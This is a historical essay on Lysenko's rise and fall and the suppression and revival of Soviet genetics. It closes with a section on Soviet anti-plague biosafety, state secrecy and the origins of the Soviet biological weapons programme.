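Stalin also read Lysenko's main speech before Lysenko gave it. On 23 July Georgy Malenkov, a senior Party leader, sent the draft to Stalin's country house. Four days later, Malenkov and Lysenko went to the Kremlin to get Stalin's approval (Medvedev, 2003, in *Stalin och Lysenko*). Gordin and colleagues note that Stalin's editing toned the speech down. He struck out the argument that all science depends on social class, and asked in the margin whether this applied to mathematics. So although Stalin ended Soviet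 genetics, he did not accept the general theory of "bourgeois science" that Lysenko had used against it.

The session ran in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August. About 700 people attended, 47 of them full members of VASKhNIL according to the official record, *О положении в биологической науке* (1948). Lysenko's speech took up the first day. On the second, the participants visited his experimental farm to see the branching wheat.

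Of the 56 speakers who followed, only eight defended genetics. Zhebrak warned that a ban would hurt farming. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii said he would accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice. Another speaker pointed out that farmers were already growing wheat and rye varieties developed by geneticists on millions of hectares.

At the end Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had "examined my report and approved it". After that, nobody could safely criticise his theory. Three of the eight recanted at once, and four did so later. Only Joseph Rapoport, a geneticist who studied how chemicals cause mutations, refused. The Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

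The Party could replace the heads of many institutions within weeks through the nomenklatura, its system for controlling senior appointments. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought against Michurinist biology. That autumn alone, 127 teachers lost their jobs, including 66 professors. In total, several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts. Officials destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant organisms that geneticists had bred for research. Prezent became head of biology at Moscow State University.

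Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and Nikolai's brother, was president of the Academy of Sciences. He publicly declared Lysenko's ideas correct and promised to eliminate the opposing kind of biology, but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." In return for his public support, the government let him carry out the purge himself, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did. Max Planck had practised the same kind of self-coordination in Germany, but Vavilov's saved some of the victims' jobs as well as the institution's procedures.

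The damage spread from genetics to other parts of biology, although Gordin and colleagues are right that Lysenkoism failed to take over physics. In 1950 similar sessions condemned leading work in physiology, microbiology and the study of cells. They praised Olga Lepeshinskaya, who claimed to have seen cells form out of shapeless living matter, and Gevork Boshyan, who claimed that viruses could turn into bacteria.

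### The inquiry into Lysenko's farm

Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin died in 1953 because he won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises of higher yields. Khrushchev greatly admired hybrid maize, the most conspicuous practical success of orthodox genetics, as Time's *Genetics* points out, but he still supported Lysenko, the field's leading opponent. After the Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, the Academy of Sciences could finally send a commission to Lysenko's farm at Lenin Hills, near Moscow.

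The commission studied about ten years of the farm's own records. It focused mainly on the dairy cattle, which Lysenko had crossed with Jersey bulls because Jersey cows give rich milk. He claimed that if farmers fed the pregnant cows well, the calves would grow large, give rich milk and pass both traits on to their descendants, even as the share of Jersey ancestry shrank. Other farms were already buying his bulls because of this claim.

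The records did not support Lysenko. Milk production per cow had fallen, and the farm had not made the comparisons needed to show whether his feeding method had any effect. Its crops had also benefited from more supplies than ordinary farms received. In 1965 the Academy's journal published the findings together with Lysenko's objections.

An audit like this could not repeat the experiments, but it needed only access to the books and permission to publish. The government could have granted both at any time since the 1930s if it had wanted to know the answer.

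### Why did the government back him?

The historian David Joravsky explained Lysenko's rise mainly by the needs of farm officials. Stalin's forced collectivization, which moved peasants' land and animals into large state-controlled farms, had thrown agriculture into crisis, and officials had to show they were doing something about it. Lysenko gave them cheap methods that promised quick results, while the geneticists asked for several years. This explanation fits the events of 1929–31 well, since the ministries adopted vernalization before Lysenko had any Marxist theory to offer. It explains less well why the government banned genetics in 1948, after officials had seen nearly twenty years of disappointing results.

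Nikolai Krementsov pays more attention to patronage and timing. He and deJong-Lambert argue that scientists on both sides looked for protectors in the Party and adapted their language to what the leaders wanted at the time. The geneticists did this skilfully during the wartime alliance with Britain and the United States, but lost when the Cold War discredited their ties to those countries. Borinskaya and colleagues think this account makes the contest look closer than it was. They say Lysenko was "guaranteed to win" because Stalin shared his view of heredity and needed someone to blame for the famine. Stalin's letter of October 1947 supports their claim that he shared Lysenko's view. But he held that view for many years while leaving genetics legal, so something else must have moved him to act in 1948, most likely the Cold War.

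Lysenko's supporters gave the credit to Marxist philosophy. Professor I. E. Glushchenko wrote after the session that only a country guided by dialectical materialism could fully develop agricultural science. The historian Loren Graham, who studied this philosophy closely, disagreed that it led to Lysenko. He showed that some Soviet scientists used it sincerely and productively in their research, and he found nothing in it that required anyone to reject genes. Geneticists also defended their work in Marxist terms. Joravsky notes that Marx and Engels mostly kept their own ventures into biology to their letters and notebooks, so Lysenko had little doctrine to enforce. He used the philosophy's vocabulary to accuse people, and the Party took the philosophy as a reason to think itself competent to judge them.

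Valery Soyfer, a geneticist who later emigrated, blamed Lysenko's rise on the dictatorship and Lysenko's dishonesty, but he also criticised scientists, including Vavilov, for promoting Lysenko while they could still have stopped him. This criticism has considerable merit. Before the revolution, two promoters, the Demchinskys, had offered a similar cure for Russia's food shortages, and it never won acceptance. But Lysenko had the backing of Vavilov, the country's most famous plant scientist, when he most needed it.

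*The Problem of Lysenkoism* (Lewontin and Levins, 1976) rejects any single-cause explanation, and the sequence of events supports this. A desperate ministry and a few hopeful scientists were enough to get vernalization onto the farms. Many governments have adopted useless farming methods and dropped them when the results came in, but the Soviet government had made it dangerous to report the results.

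### Did Lysenko cause the famine?

The Soviet famine of 1932–33, in which about 6 million people died, was caused by collectivization and the state's seizure of grain, and made worse by drought and crop failures. Lysenko was then a laboratory head in Odessa. The government did not order farms to start using vernalization until 1931, and even in 1935 vernalized crops covered a small part of the country's fields. Many popular accounts still blame him for mass starvation. A caption in the Huxley article says that political faith in his pseudoscience "led to mass famine", which is wrong if it refers to the famine of 1932–33. That famine helped to make Lysenko's career, because it left the government desperate for a quick remedy.

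The harm his methods did is harder to measure. Farms put labour and seed into vernalization and got almost nothing in return. The historian of science Robert Young reports Lewontin and Levins's findings that Lysenkoism does not seem to have reduced wheat yields and that "cluster planting" wasted an estimated one billion roubles. In this scheme, also Lysenko's, farmers sowed tree seeds close together because he denied that plants of the same species compete.

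The finding about wheat is weaker evidence than it seems that Lysenko did little harm. Lewontin and Levins were Marxists with some sympathy for the Soviet experiment, though their argument rests on the statistics. The bigger problem is that weather, machinery and fertiliser also affect yields, so a steady national average cannot show what farmers would have harvested with better seed. Some breeders also kept using genetics while claiming to follow Lysenko, which would have reduced the damage.

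The largest loss was probably the crop varieties that nobody bred. Lysenko's rule removed many of the country's best plant scientists and kept a generation of students from learning genetics, just as breeders abroad were using it to raise yields. Lysenko also wrote a scientific memorandum supporting Khrushchev's Virgin Lands campaign of 1954, which ploughed up vast areas of dry grassland. The campaign's disastrous results were among the main charges against Khrushchev when he fell, though he might well have gone ahead without the memorandum, since the project was his own.

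## Where did genetics survive, and how did it return?

Soviet genetics survived Lysenko mainly in places that biologists did not control. The 1948 session drove geneticists out of universities and agricultural institutes, but some eventually found work with physicists and chemists, who hired them to study radiation or chemicals and let them study heredity too. The physicists could do this because the government needed nuclear weapons and had mostly left physics alone. Genetics laboratories reopened within ten years, but Soviet scientists could not freely discuss the ban until the 1980s.

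### The seeds and the breeders

The oldest refuge was the seed collection at Nikolai Vavilov's institute in Leningrad. It held around 200,000 samples of crop plants from all over the world when the German army cut off the city in September 1941. Hundreds of thousands of people starved during the siege, which lasted until January 1944. The institute's staff sent part of the collection away and stayed to guard the rest. They fought off rats and burned any wood they could find to keep the potatoes from freezing. Several of them, including Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the rice, starved to death surrounded by food.

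The institute's staff were protecting the seeds from hunger and war, not from Lysenko, whose ally Iohann Eichfeld already ran it. The collection probably outlasted Lysenko's rule because any breeder needs a wide choice of parent plants, whether or not they believe in genes. By contrast, the mutant organisms that officials destroyed in 1948 were useful only to geneticists.

Some knowledge of genetics survived by being passed off as Lysenko's biology. The breeder Pavel Lukyanenko, a student of Vavilov's, had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the 1948 session he said that his work was based on Lysenko's Michurinist biology. Borinskaya and colleagues take his speech as a sign that leading breeders still relied on Vavilov's work while pretending to use Lysenko's methods. They add that Eichfeld himself understood very well what genetics did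 for breeding.

Breeders who disguised their methods kept good wheat in the fields, but this also let Lysenko take credit for the results. They also couldn't openly teach those methods to students.

### Why was the attack on physics called off?

In the autumn of 1948, Soviet physics looked likely to suffer the same fate as genetics. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, uses archives to trace the plan against physics to a quarrel within the profession. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences, whose members dominated the journals and had better resources. The academicians thought the university protected poor science. In 1944 the university's physics department had refused to return Igor Tamm, a leading theorist, to the chair he had held before the war. Lysenko's victory gave the university physicists a model for a counterattack.

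That November, officials drafted a letter asking the Party to allow a conference on "idealism" in physics. Idealism was the Marxist term for philosophies that make reality depend on the mind, and critics found it in some interpretations of quantum mechanics. The letter was to go out in the names of the minister of higher education and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president. Vavilov added a phrase giving the Academy a part in the conference. Lysenko had kept the Academy out of his session until it was too late to intervene, and Vavilov evidently did not want that to happen again.

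The organisers expected 600 participants on 21 March 1949 and held 41 long rehearsals over three months. In late January a campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of them Jewish, peaked with an editorial in the Party newspaper *Pravda*, and the university's supporters began making that accusation too. They attacked the physicist Yakov Frenkel with quotations from 1931. By mid-March the committee had drafted a resolution that criticised Frenkel, Pyotr Kapitza and others and also asked for more research money for universities.

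Nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism, and the critics did not attack scientists working on the atomic bomb project. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory.

The conference never met. According to a famous story, the bomb saved physics. In one version, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb project for the Party leadership, suggested to its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that they purge quantum mechanics and relativity. Kurchatov answered that the bomb's design depended on both. Beria told Stalin, and the attack was called off. Kowalski passed this version on to a physics mailing list, quoting a book whose author had heard it from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin. David Holloway accepts the story in his history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

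Kojevnikov found no document to support the story. The archives show that on 2 April the minister proposed a new date, 10 May, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later the head of the Party's propaganda department also advised the Party Secretariat to postpone the meeting, but did not suggest a date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently with little discussion, while Vavilov was probably present on other business. Nobody ever set a new date. Kojevnikov thinks this was a subtle intrigue, and that Kurchatov, who tested his first bomb only that August, did not yet have the influence the story gives him.

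Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues to the contrary that physicists effectively used their weapons work as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and so saved physics from the fate of biology. Borinskaya and colleagues also say that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the conference.

The lack of documents is weak evidence against a private conversation between Kurchatov and Beria, since neither man had a reason to record it. But in the story, Kurchatov rescues theories that the draft resolution did not condemn. The bomb's influence is easier to see in the preparations for the meeting, when the accusers avoided anyone working on the bomb. It probably limited how far the attack could go, while Vavilov's manoeuvring probably decided what happened to the meeting.

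The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, gave another explanation for why physics survived such attacks. He credited brave leaders such as Frenkel and Tamm, and the absence of a charlatan like Lysenko. Genetics had brave leaders too, so courage can't explain the difference. The absence of a Lysenko probably mattered more. Lysenko had promised Stalin bigger harvests, but the critics of relativity could promise nothing comparable. As in Germany, only the orthodox physicists could promise weapons.

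Usefulness did not protect every physicist. In October 1950 Abram Joffe gave up the directorship of his institute in Leningrad after a meeting with Sergei Vavilov. Kojevnikov connects Joffe's departure with the government's growing antisemitism.

### The Letter of Three Hundred

Lysenko had begun to lose influence before Stalin died. In 1951 the Party expelled his chief ideologist, Isaak Prezent. The next year, with Stalin's permission, a botanical journal printed an article against Lysenko's theory of how species form. Nikita Khrushchev then came to power and supported Lysenko, but he also eased censorship, and scientists and farm workers sent the authorities a great many complaints about Lysenko's methods. The discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953 showed how a molecule could carry heredity. Borinskaya and colleagues write that the discovery made the absurdity of Lysenko's ideas clear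 even to people outside biology.

In 1955 the biologists Vladimir Aleksandrov, Dmitry Lebedev and Yuri Olenov wrote to the Party's leaders and collected signatures. The encyclopedia article *Letter of Three Hundred* describes a series of letters, the most important being a 21-page memorandum sent on 11 October. The memorandum assessed the state of Soviet biology and sharply criticised Lysenko's theories and practical work. Its signatories wanted the Party to end his domination of biology.

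More than 300 scientists signed, including Tamm, Lev Landau and Vitaly Ginzburg, all future Nobel laureates in physics, and the nuclear weapons designers Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich. The Party had dismissed geneticists as "fly breeders" with a grudge against a practical man, but it could not easily dismiss its own weapons designers that way. In April 1956 the leadership received another letter, *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956), which defended physical and mathematical methods in biology against Lysenko and his followers.

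The campaign partly succeeded. Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL, the agricultural academy, in 1956, and geneticists gained some freedom to work. But he remained Khrushchev's adviser on agriculture, criticising him was still unsafe, and he briefly regained the presidency in 1961–62. The letter's own effect is hard to isolate, because Khrushchev's relaxation of censorship and repression had made it possible for people to sign and might have weakened Lysenko anyway.

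### Laboratories under other names

The new genetics laboratories of 1956–57 opened in or close to the Academy's physics institutes. Nikolai Dubinin, a prominent geneticist who had spent the years since 1948 studying birds at a forestry institute, set up a laboratory of radiation genetics at the Institute of Biophysics. Joseph Rapoport, the only person who had refused to recant after the 1948 session, joined the Institute of Chemical Physics. Its director, Nikolai Semenov, had just won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Rapoport studied chemicals that cause mutations, so he could plausibly describe his work as chemistry.

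These arrangements worked because physics and chemistry institutes were outside the Academy's biology division, which had to promote Michurinist biology. Their directors could hire a geneticist as a radiation specialist without asking a Lysenkoist for approval. The government also needed people who understood mutations, because it was testing bombs and building reactors, and radiation damages genes.

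The secret police began using geneticists this way before the ban. At the end of 1946 they set up Laboratory B in the Urals village of Sungul and staffed it partly with labour camp prisoners and interned Germans. One prisoner was the geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky, whom they had arrested in Berlin in 1945. He studied the biological effects of radiation there while geneticists outside were losing their jobs.

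Kurchatov's institute became a refuge for genetics in 1958. Kurchatov and his colleague Anatoly Aleksandrov drafted a government decision to support biology connected with nuclear engineering, and the institute set up a radiobiology division. One of its laboratory heads was Sos Alikhanian, who had defended genetics at the 1948 session and then recanted. He had since worked on microbes at an institute for antibiotics, where nobody could call his research useless. In 1978 the division became the Institute of Molecular Genetics.

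The biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt wanted an institute for molecular biology. According to *In the Front Line of World Science*, he had the backing of the Academy's president and of Kurchatov, Kapitza and Tamm. Even with their support, he could not put "molecular biology" in the institute's name. It opened in 1959 as the Institute of Radiation and Physicochemical Biology, and was renamed for molecular biology only after Khrushchev's fall.

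The boldest venture was the Institute of Cytology and Genetics, which the Academy founded in 1957 in Akademgorodok, its new science town near Novosibirsk. In Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*, a Moscow State University graduate recalls arriving with the "first landing party" in May 1958 and calls the institute "a daring challenge" to the country's top officials.

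Ichikawa's *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony* concludes from the minutes of the Academy's meetings that scientists from the defence projects won the argument for genetics by pointing to the military importance of radiation's effects on living things. Historians had previously explained the revival of genetics by events in Soviet agriculture or by scientists' struggle for control of their own field. On Ichikawa's account, the military argument protected the Siberian institute more than its distance from Lysenko's offices in Moscow did. In 1959 Khrushchev publicly attacked Dubinin, the institute's first director, who soon lost the post. Another geneticist, Dmitry Belyaev, replaced him and kept the institute going.

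Patrons funded the research they needed, such as work on radiation, so genetics recovered earliest in subjects useful to the military, industry or medicine. It recovered late in agriculture, where Lysenko had done the most damage. Relying on the military also had dangers, as became clear in the 1970s when the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov sought its support for molecular biology.

### Why did Lysenko fall only after Khrushchev?

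By the early 1960s few leading scientists took Lysenko seriously, but his power depended on Khrushchev, not on them.

The Academy finally defied both men in June 1964, when its biology division proposed Lysenko's associate Nikolai Nuzhdin for membership. According to Kojevnikov, several physicists and mathematicians agreed beforehand to vote him down. Engelhardt questioned Nuzhdin's qualifications, and Tamm said Nuzhdin had opposed new discoveries about the structure of genes. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, knew nothing of the plan, but he stood up and said that Nuzhdin and Lysenko shared responsibility for a shameful period in Soviet science. Lysenko protested furiously, but the Academy rejected Nuzhdin.

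Sakharov's remark went further than his colleagues' because it implied that the Party had been wrong to back Lysenko in 1948. Khrushchev told the Central Committee in July that if the Academy meddled in politics, "we dissolve the Academy to hell".

In October the Central Committee removed Khrushchev instead. Its list of his mistakes included his tactless treatment of the Academy and, further down, his support for Lysenko. The Party had not deposed him over genetics, but his removal left Lysenko without a patron. The inquiry into Lysenko's farm began soon afterwards, and genetics returned in 1965, when the case against vernalization had been strong for almost thirty years.

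### Lysenkoism in other countries

The 1948 session affected the Soviet Union's allies almost at once, and nearly all of them made schools or universities teach Michurinist biology. How long Michurinist biology lasted in each country depended a good deal on who led its scientists.

In East Germany, the geneticist Hans Stubbe was president of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences, much the same position that Lysenko held in Moscow, and also directed the plant research institute at Gatersleben. These posts allowed him to test Lysenko's claims and publish the results, which Soviet geneticists could not do.

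Stubbe tested Lysenko's claim about graft hybrids by grafting together tomato varieties with clearly different inherited traits and growing the next generations from their seed. If Lysenko was right, some offspring should have shown traits from the other half of the graft. Stubbe found no such hybrids and published the result in 1954. He also tried and failed to turn winter wheat into spring wheat by Lysenko's methods.

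Borinskaya and colleagues could name almost nobody in East Germany who tried to show the inheritance of acquired traits, apart from Georg Schneider, who worked with axolotls, a kind of salamander. Stubbe's position and results were reasons for this, and the open border in Berlin was probably another. Until 1961, East German scientists could leave for the West through the city, so the government had to be careful about driving them out.

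Other countries took up the doctrine and dropped it at different speeds. Hungarian scientists began criticising it in 1953, the year Stalin died. In Poland, where the authorities had imposed it by administrative order, articles supporting it disappeared from the press after 1956. Most Czechoslovak biologists had rejected it by the late 1950s, but in Romania it lasted until the mid-1960s. Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia recovered before the Soviet Union, perhaps because none of their leaders had staked as much on Lysenko as Khrushchev had.

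China's Communist government adopted Michurinist biology soon after it took power in 1949. The geneticist C. C. Li fled to Hong Kong the following year. In 1956 the leadership changed course under Mao Zedong's slogan "let a hundred schools of thought contend", and in August geneticists and Michurinists met for two weeks in Qingdao. Officials told both sides that they could continue their research and teaching, and that the Party would not settle the question for them.

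The Qingdao meeting was almost the reverse of the Moscow session of 1948. But the Chinese scientists owed their new freedom to a political decision, which the leadership could reverse. In 1957 the leadership began a campaign against intellectuals who had spoken too freely, and geneticists were again persecuted along with other scientists.

### What did foreign protests achieve?

Scientists abroad condemned the 1948 session. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who still believed in communism, and the British physiologist Henry Dale resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In Britain, three leading geneticists attacked Lysenko in the magazine *The Listener*. J. B. S. Haldane, a prominent geneticist and a member of the British Communist Party, avoided criticizing Lysenko strongly for a time but later left the party.

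These protests did not reverse the ban or, as far as is known, get any dismissed geneticist reinstated. The Soviet Academy publicly denounced Muller in response. By 1948 it was easy to present foreign criticism as an enemy attack. Muller and Dale also gave up their standing as members of the Academy by resigning, though probably no one there would have listened to them.

The protests had more effect outside the Soviet Union. Italian geneticists used the session to split from the Michurinists and form separate organisations. In Japan, where scientists had little clear information about what had happened in Moscow, specialists kept discussing Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s.

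Foreign scientists probably helped their Soviet colleagues most by continuing to do genetics. Tamm and other physicists could use the double helix and the research that followed it to show how far the Soviet Union was falling behind in a science that mattered for medicine and defence. That argument did not depend on anyone's opinion of Lysenko.

### How long did recovery take?

Knowledge of genetics came back fairly quickly because scientists abroad had preserved and added to it. Genetics laboratories were operating by 1956–57. At Leningrad State University, two supporters of genetics headed the biology faculty from 1953 to 1955, and Mikhail Navashin began lecturing on genetics in 1955. But students had no new Soviet genetics textbook until 1963, and the subject did not return to the general curriculum until after Khrushchev's fall.

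Replacing the people took longer. Many geneticists had died or left science, but by the early 1960s several of those who remained headed genetics departments in medical institutes, according to the Research Centre of Medical Genetics' *History of RCMG*. The refuges trained other geneticists. *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists* notes that three successive directors of Moscow's institute of medical genetics came from radiation genetics.

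Most of Lysenko's supporters kept their jobs too. After 1964 they still led VASKhNIL and many departments in agricultural colleges, where they trained new followers. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978.

| | First signs of recovery | Fuller recovery | Years after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Genetics laboratories open in physics institutes, 1956–57 | Genetics returns to general teaching, about 1965 | 8 to 17 |
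| Trained people | Dismissed biologists return to Leningrad State University, 1953–55 | Lobanov leaves VASKhNIL, 1978 | 5 to 30 |
| Open criticism | A botanical journal prints an attack on Lysenko's theory, 1952 | Scientists can discuss the ban and its causes, mid-1980s to about 1990 | 4 to about 40 |

Open criticism recovered slowest because it involved the Party's conduct. Kojevnikov describes a polite settlement after 1964, in which the Party stopped taking sides in scientific disputes and scientists stopped questioning its rule. Geneticists could now say that genes existed and that Lysenko's cattle gave less milk than he claimed, but they could not ask in print who had put him in charge.

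The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the affair that circulated in secret copies because no Soviet publisher could print it. After an English translation came out, the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital, and later they barred him from returning from a research visit to London. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that others who tried to record the events, among them Valery Soyfer and Raissa Berg, were treated similarly. People could discuss the subject openly only under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader.

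The argument over Lysenko has since revived. In 2014 a Russian culture ministry programme supported a book by one of his students that portrayed Lysenko as a great scientist who had saved the country from famine. This time Russian geneticists and historians could publish their replies.

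## Did secrecy undermine Soviet biosafety?

Soviet microbiologists became very good at handling dangerous microbes, but secrecy often stopped them from warning the public, and sometimes one another, when something went wrong. Genetics had survived Lysenko partly because physicists with military patrons sheltered it. In the early 1970s, biologists secured military patrons of their own by offering to work on weapons.

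Biosafety means the rules and practices that keep dangerous organisms from harming people. A laboratory that works with such organisms must protect its workers from infection, contain the organisms, and tell the public when containment fails. A dictatorship can do a great deal to protect workers and contain organisms by paying for training and equipment and enforcing discipline. But a scientist there needs the government's permission to tell the public about a leak, and the government may want to hide it.

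### The anti-plague system

Plague is a bacterial disease of wild rodents, and fleas carry it to people. When it infects the lungs, patients can also pass it to one another through the air. *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2006) reports that Kazakhstan recorded 1,369 cases between 1919 and 1929, 1,337 of them fatal.

The Soviet government fought plague by rebuilding a small network of tsarist laboratories. In October 1918, during the civil war, it opened an institute in Saratov, on the Volga, that became known as Mikrob and later led the network. At first, doctors travelled to outbreaks on horses, camels or even cows, with no effective treatment and no reliable protective equipment. Many died of the diseases they were fighting.

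In 1930 the Soviet authorities arrested leading microbiologists in several cities, including the director of the Saratov institute, as Vasiliev recounts in *The Tragedy of Russian Microbiology* (1992).

The anti-plague system still kept growing and took on other dangerous diseases, such as cholera and anthrax. By 1976 it had 87 institutes and stations, and in the 1960s and 1970s it employed more than 14,000 people, about half of them scientists. Mikrob set standards for the whole system. New employees took a six-month course there before starting work. Later they took three-month courses, offered at five of the institutes, that combined lectures with laboratory practice. Staff earned 10 to 50 per cent more than other public health workers and could retire early, which attracted well-qualified applicants.

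The system relied heavily on workers' skill. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Activities in the Republics of the Former Soviet Union* (2010) reports that scientists traditionally wore protective suits and worked meticulously with plague at an open bench, rather than in a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne microbes away from the worker. This can be safe for careful, well-trained people, but a cabinet also gives some protection to workers who are tired or make a mistake.

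From the 1960s the system also had emergency teams of about 20 people that could set up a laboratory at an outbreak within hours. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, thinks their methods were old-fashioned by Western standards but worked well in experienced hands. He adds that Soviet officials could impose a harsh quarantine at short notice and expect people to obey it.

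The system's contribution is hard to measure. *Historical Assessment and Mapping of Human Plague, Kazakhstan, 1926–2003* counts 565 human cases in 82 outbreaks, with about four-fifths of the cases in large outbreaks up to 1948. Cases fell substantially between 1950 and 1990, a period that *Epidemiological and Epizootological Monitoring and Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Plague in Natural Foci* associates with steady surveillance. But antibiotics arrived in 1947–48, so they must explain part of the decline.

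### The plague case in Moscow

The best-known test of these skills began when Abram Berlin, a plague researcher, accidentally infected himself in the laboratory while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress before he knew he was ill. He and two people who caught the disease from him died. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, credits the local health authorities with stopping the disease from spreading further.

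Zilinskas dates the accident to 1937 and says that Berlin was deputy director of an army biological weapons institute. He writes that the Kremlin then moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres from Moscow because it had endangered the capital. Natalia Rapoport, in the preface to her story *It's Only the Plague* (2021), writes instead that Berlin died on 8 December 1939 and came from Mikrob, the public health institute in Saratov. Her father, a pathologist, performed the autopsy on Simon Gorelik, a doctor who died fighting the outbreak.

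Rapoport is probably right about the date, since she names the day and the hospital and heard the story from a participant. She also identifies the disease as pneumonic plague, the form that infects the lungs, whereas Zilinskas calls it bubonic. Pneumonic plague would better explain how Berlin infected others so quickly. If she is right, the accident cannot have caused the army institute to move in 1937, and it is evidence about safety in public health laboratories rather than in the weapons programme.

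In both accounts, the authorities contained the outbreak. Rapoport writes that the secret police found and quarantined people who had met Berlin. To prevent panic, nobody used the word "plague", and the police disguised the quarantine as ordinary arrests, which were common enough in 1939 to surprise no one. Prosecutors began investigating how Berlin had become infected but soon dropped the case, so other laboratories had no official findings to learn from.

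Secrecy meant that the police had to find every contact themselves. A passenger who had shared a train compartment with Berlin would not have known to come forward, or to see a doctor about a cough. Secrecy arguably had a benefit too, because frightened people might otherwise have fled Moscow and taken the disease with them. The quarantine succeeded even though contacts were harder to find, perhaps because Berlin had spent so little time in the city.

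### How secrecy hampered doctors

In 1938 the Soviet government decided it had eradicated plague and cholera, and from then on it treated every outbreak as a state secret. Kazakhstan alone had large plague outbreaks in 1945, 1947 and 1948. Doctors reported these diseases on numbered forms, such as Form 30 for cholera and Form 100 for plague, and officials eventually removed the disease names altogether. The country's statistics office had designed this code to protect the government's claims about public health, not military secrets.

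Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes two ways the policy made epidemics harder to fight. Many scientists were unprepared for a disease because they believed their country no longer had it. The authorities also hid the true number of patients from the people responding to the outbreak. A team told of ten cases when there are a hundred will bring too little medicine and close off too small an area.

Reporting a danger could also get a scientist into trouble. In 1965, during a cholera epidemic in neighbouring Uzbekistan and Afghanistan, a scientist at the anti-plague station in Ashkhabad, the capital of Soviet Turkmenistan, found cholera bacteria in the local water. Local officials denied that the city had cholera and accused the scientist of putting bacteria from the station's collection into the water. Researchers from Mikrob and the Rostov anti-plague institute then compared bacteria from the water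 and the collection and found that they were different.

This was a good result for the scientist and for the practice of checking evidence, but it happened only because outside experts were already in the region for the epidemic. Breeders who reported that Lysenko's wheat had failed had risked the same accusation of sabotage and rarely found such independent judges.

The government hid its cholera outbreaks of the 1960s and 1970s from other countries too. It did not report them to the World Health Organization, because it saw cholera as a disease of poor countries and was embarrassed to have it.

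### Defence as a cover story

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in 1928. Over the following decades the military increasingly used the anti-plague system for secret work, at first mainly on defence. This defensive research, code-named Problem 5, included detecting an attack, developing vaccines and testing antibiotics. Most of the anti-plague scientists who carried out its tasks had never heard of Problem 5. Institute directors sometimes spent hours translating coded orders into language their staff could understand, then turning the results back into code.

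Every country needs some defence against infectious disease, so defensive research was also a convenient cover story, or "legend", as Soviet officials called it. If a local official asked what a weapons laboratory was doing, its staff could say that the work was defensive and therefore secret. This was hard to disprove because much of the equipment would have looked the same for weapons work as for defensive work.

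The weapons institutes also benefited from microbes and research findings that anti-plague scientists had collected to protect the public. From the early 1960s, military officers took over some leading anti-plague institutes. One general came to Mikrob from the army's biological institute in Kirov and brought several associates. The Rostov institute cut back its public health work sharply and handed over three of its regional stations to other institutes. In exchange, the institutes that worked for the military received more money, larger staffs and newer equipment.

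The government had taken control of these institutes' money, leadership and findings but left much of their safety training in place. It had no reason to end the training, since a weapons laboratory also needs people who can handle microbes without infecting themselves.

However, some safety knowledge disappeared into secret archives. The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which coordinated Problem 5, collected more than 30 volumes of research on defence against biological attack. In the mid-1990s Yuri Suchkov, a scientist at the institute and its former director, asked to publish parts of them, such as the sections on decontamination. A general objected, and Suchkov was refused. Some of the volumes contained articles that were already available in ordinary journals.

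### Ovchinnikov's bargain

By the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was making little progress. Military leaders thought nuclear weapons far more important, and Lysenko's long dominance of Soviet biology had left few microbiologists who understood modern genetics. Meanwhile, scientists in the United States were developing recombinant DNA technology, which joins DNA from different organisms and lets researchers give a cell new genes.

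Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up. He joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He soon became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. In 1970 or 1971, he reportedly wrote to the Party leadership, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons.

According to colleagues, Ovchinnikov said that the leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits that the quotation may be apocryphal. Several former weapons scientists said that he had little interest in weapons themselves, and saw them as a way to gain power and direct money to scientists he favoured.

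Ovchinnikov went much further than the physicists who had sheltered geneticists in the 1950s. He helped create a new weapons programme to get money for molecular biology, and he got it. Five institutes of the Academy, including his own, took part in the work, and decades later one of his successors as director still praised him for convincing the country's leaders to invest in "biosecurity".

Ovchinnikov could not have done this alone. The armed forces' General Staff had the final say on new weapons, and General Yefim Smirnov had been promoting biological weapons there for years. Soviet leaders also distrusted President Richard Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was ending its own programme. The American government had deepened that distrust with a deception operation that falsely implied it still had a secret programme, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *The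 History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Ovchinnikov probably provided the scientific case for something that powerful officers already wanted.

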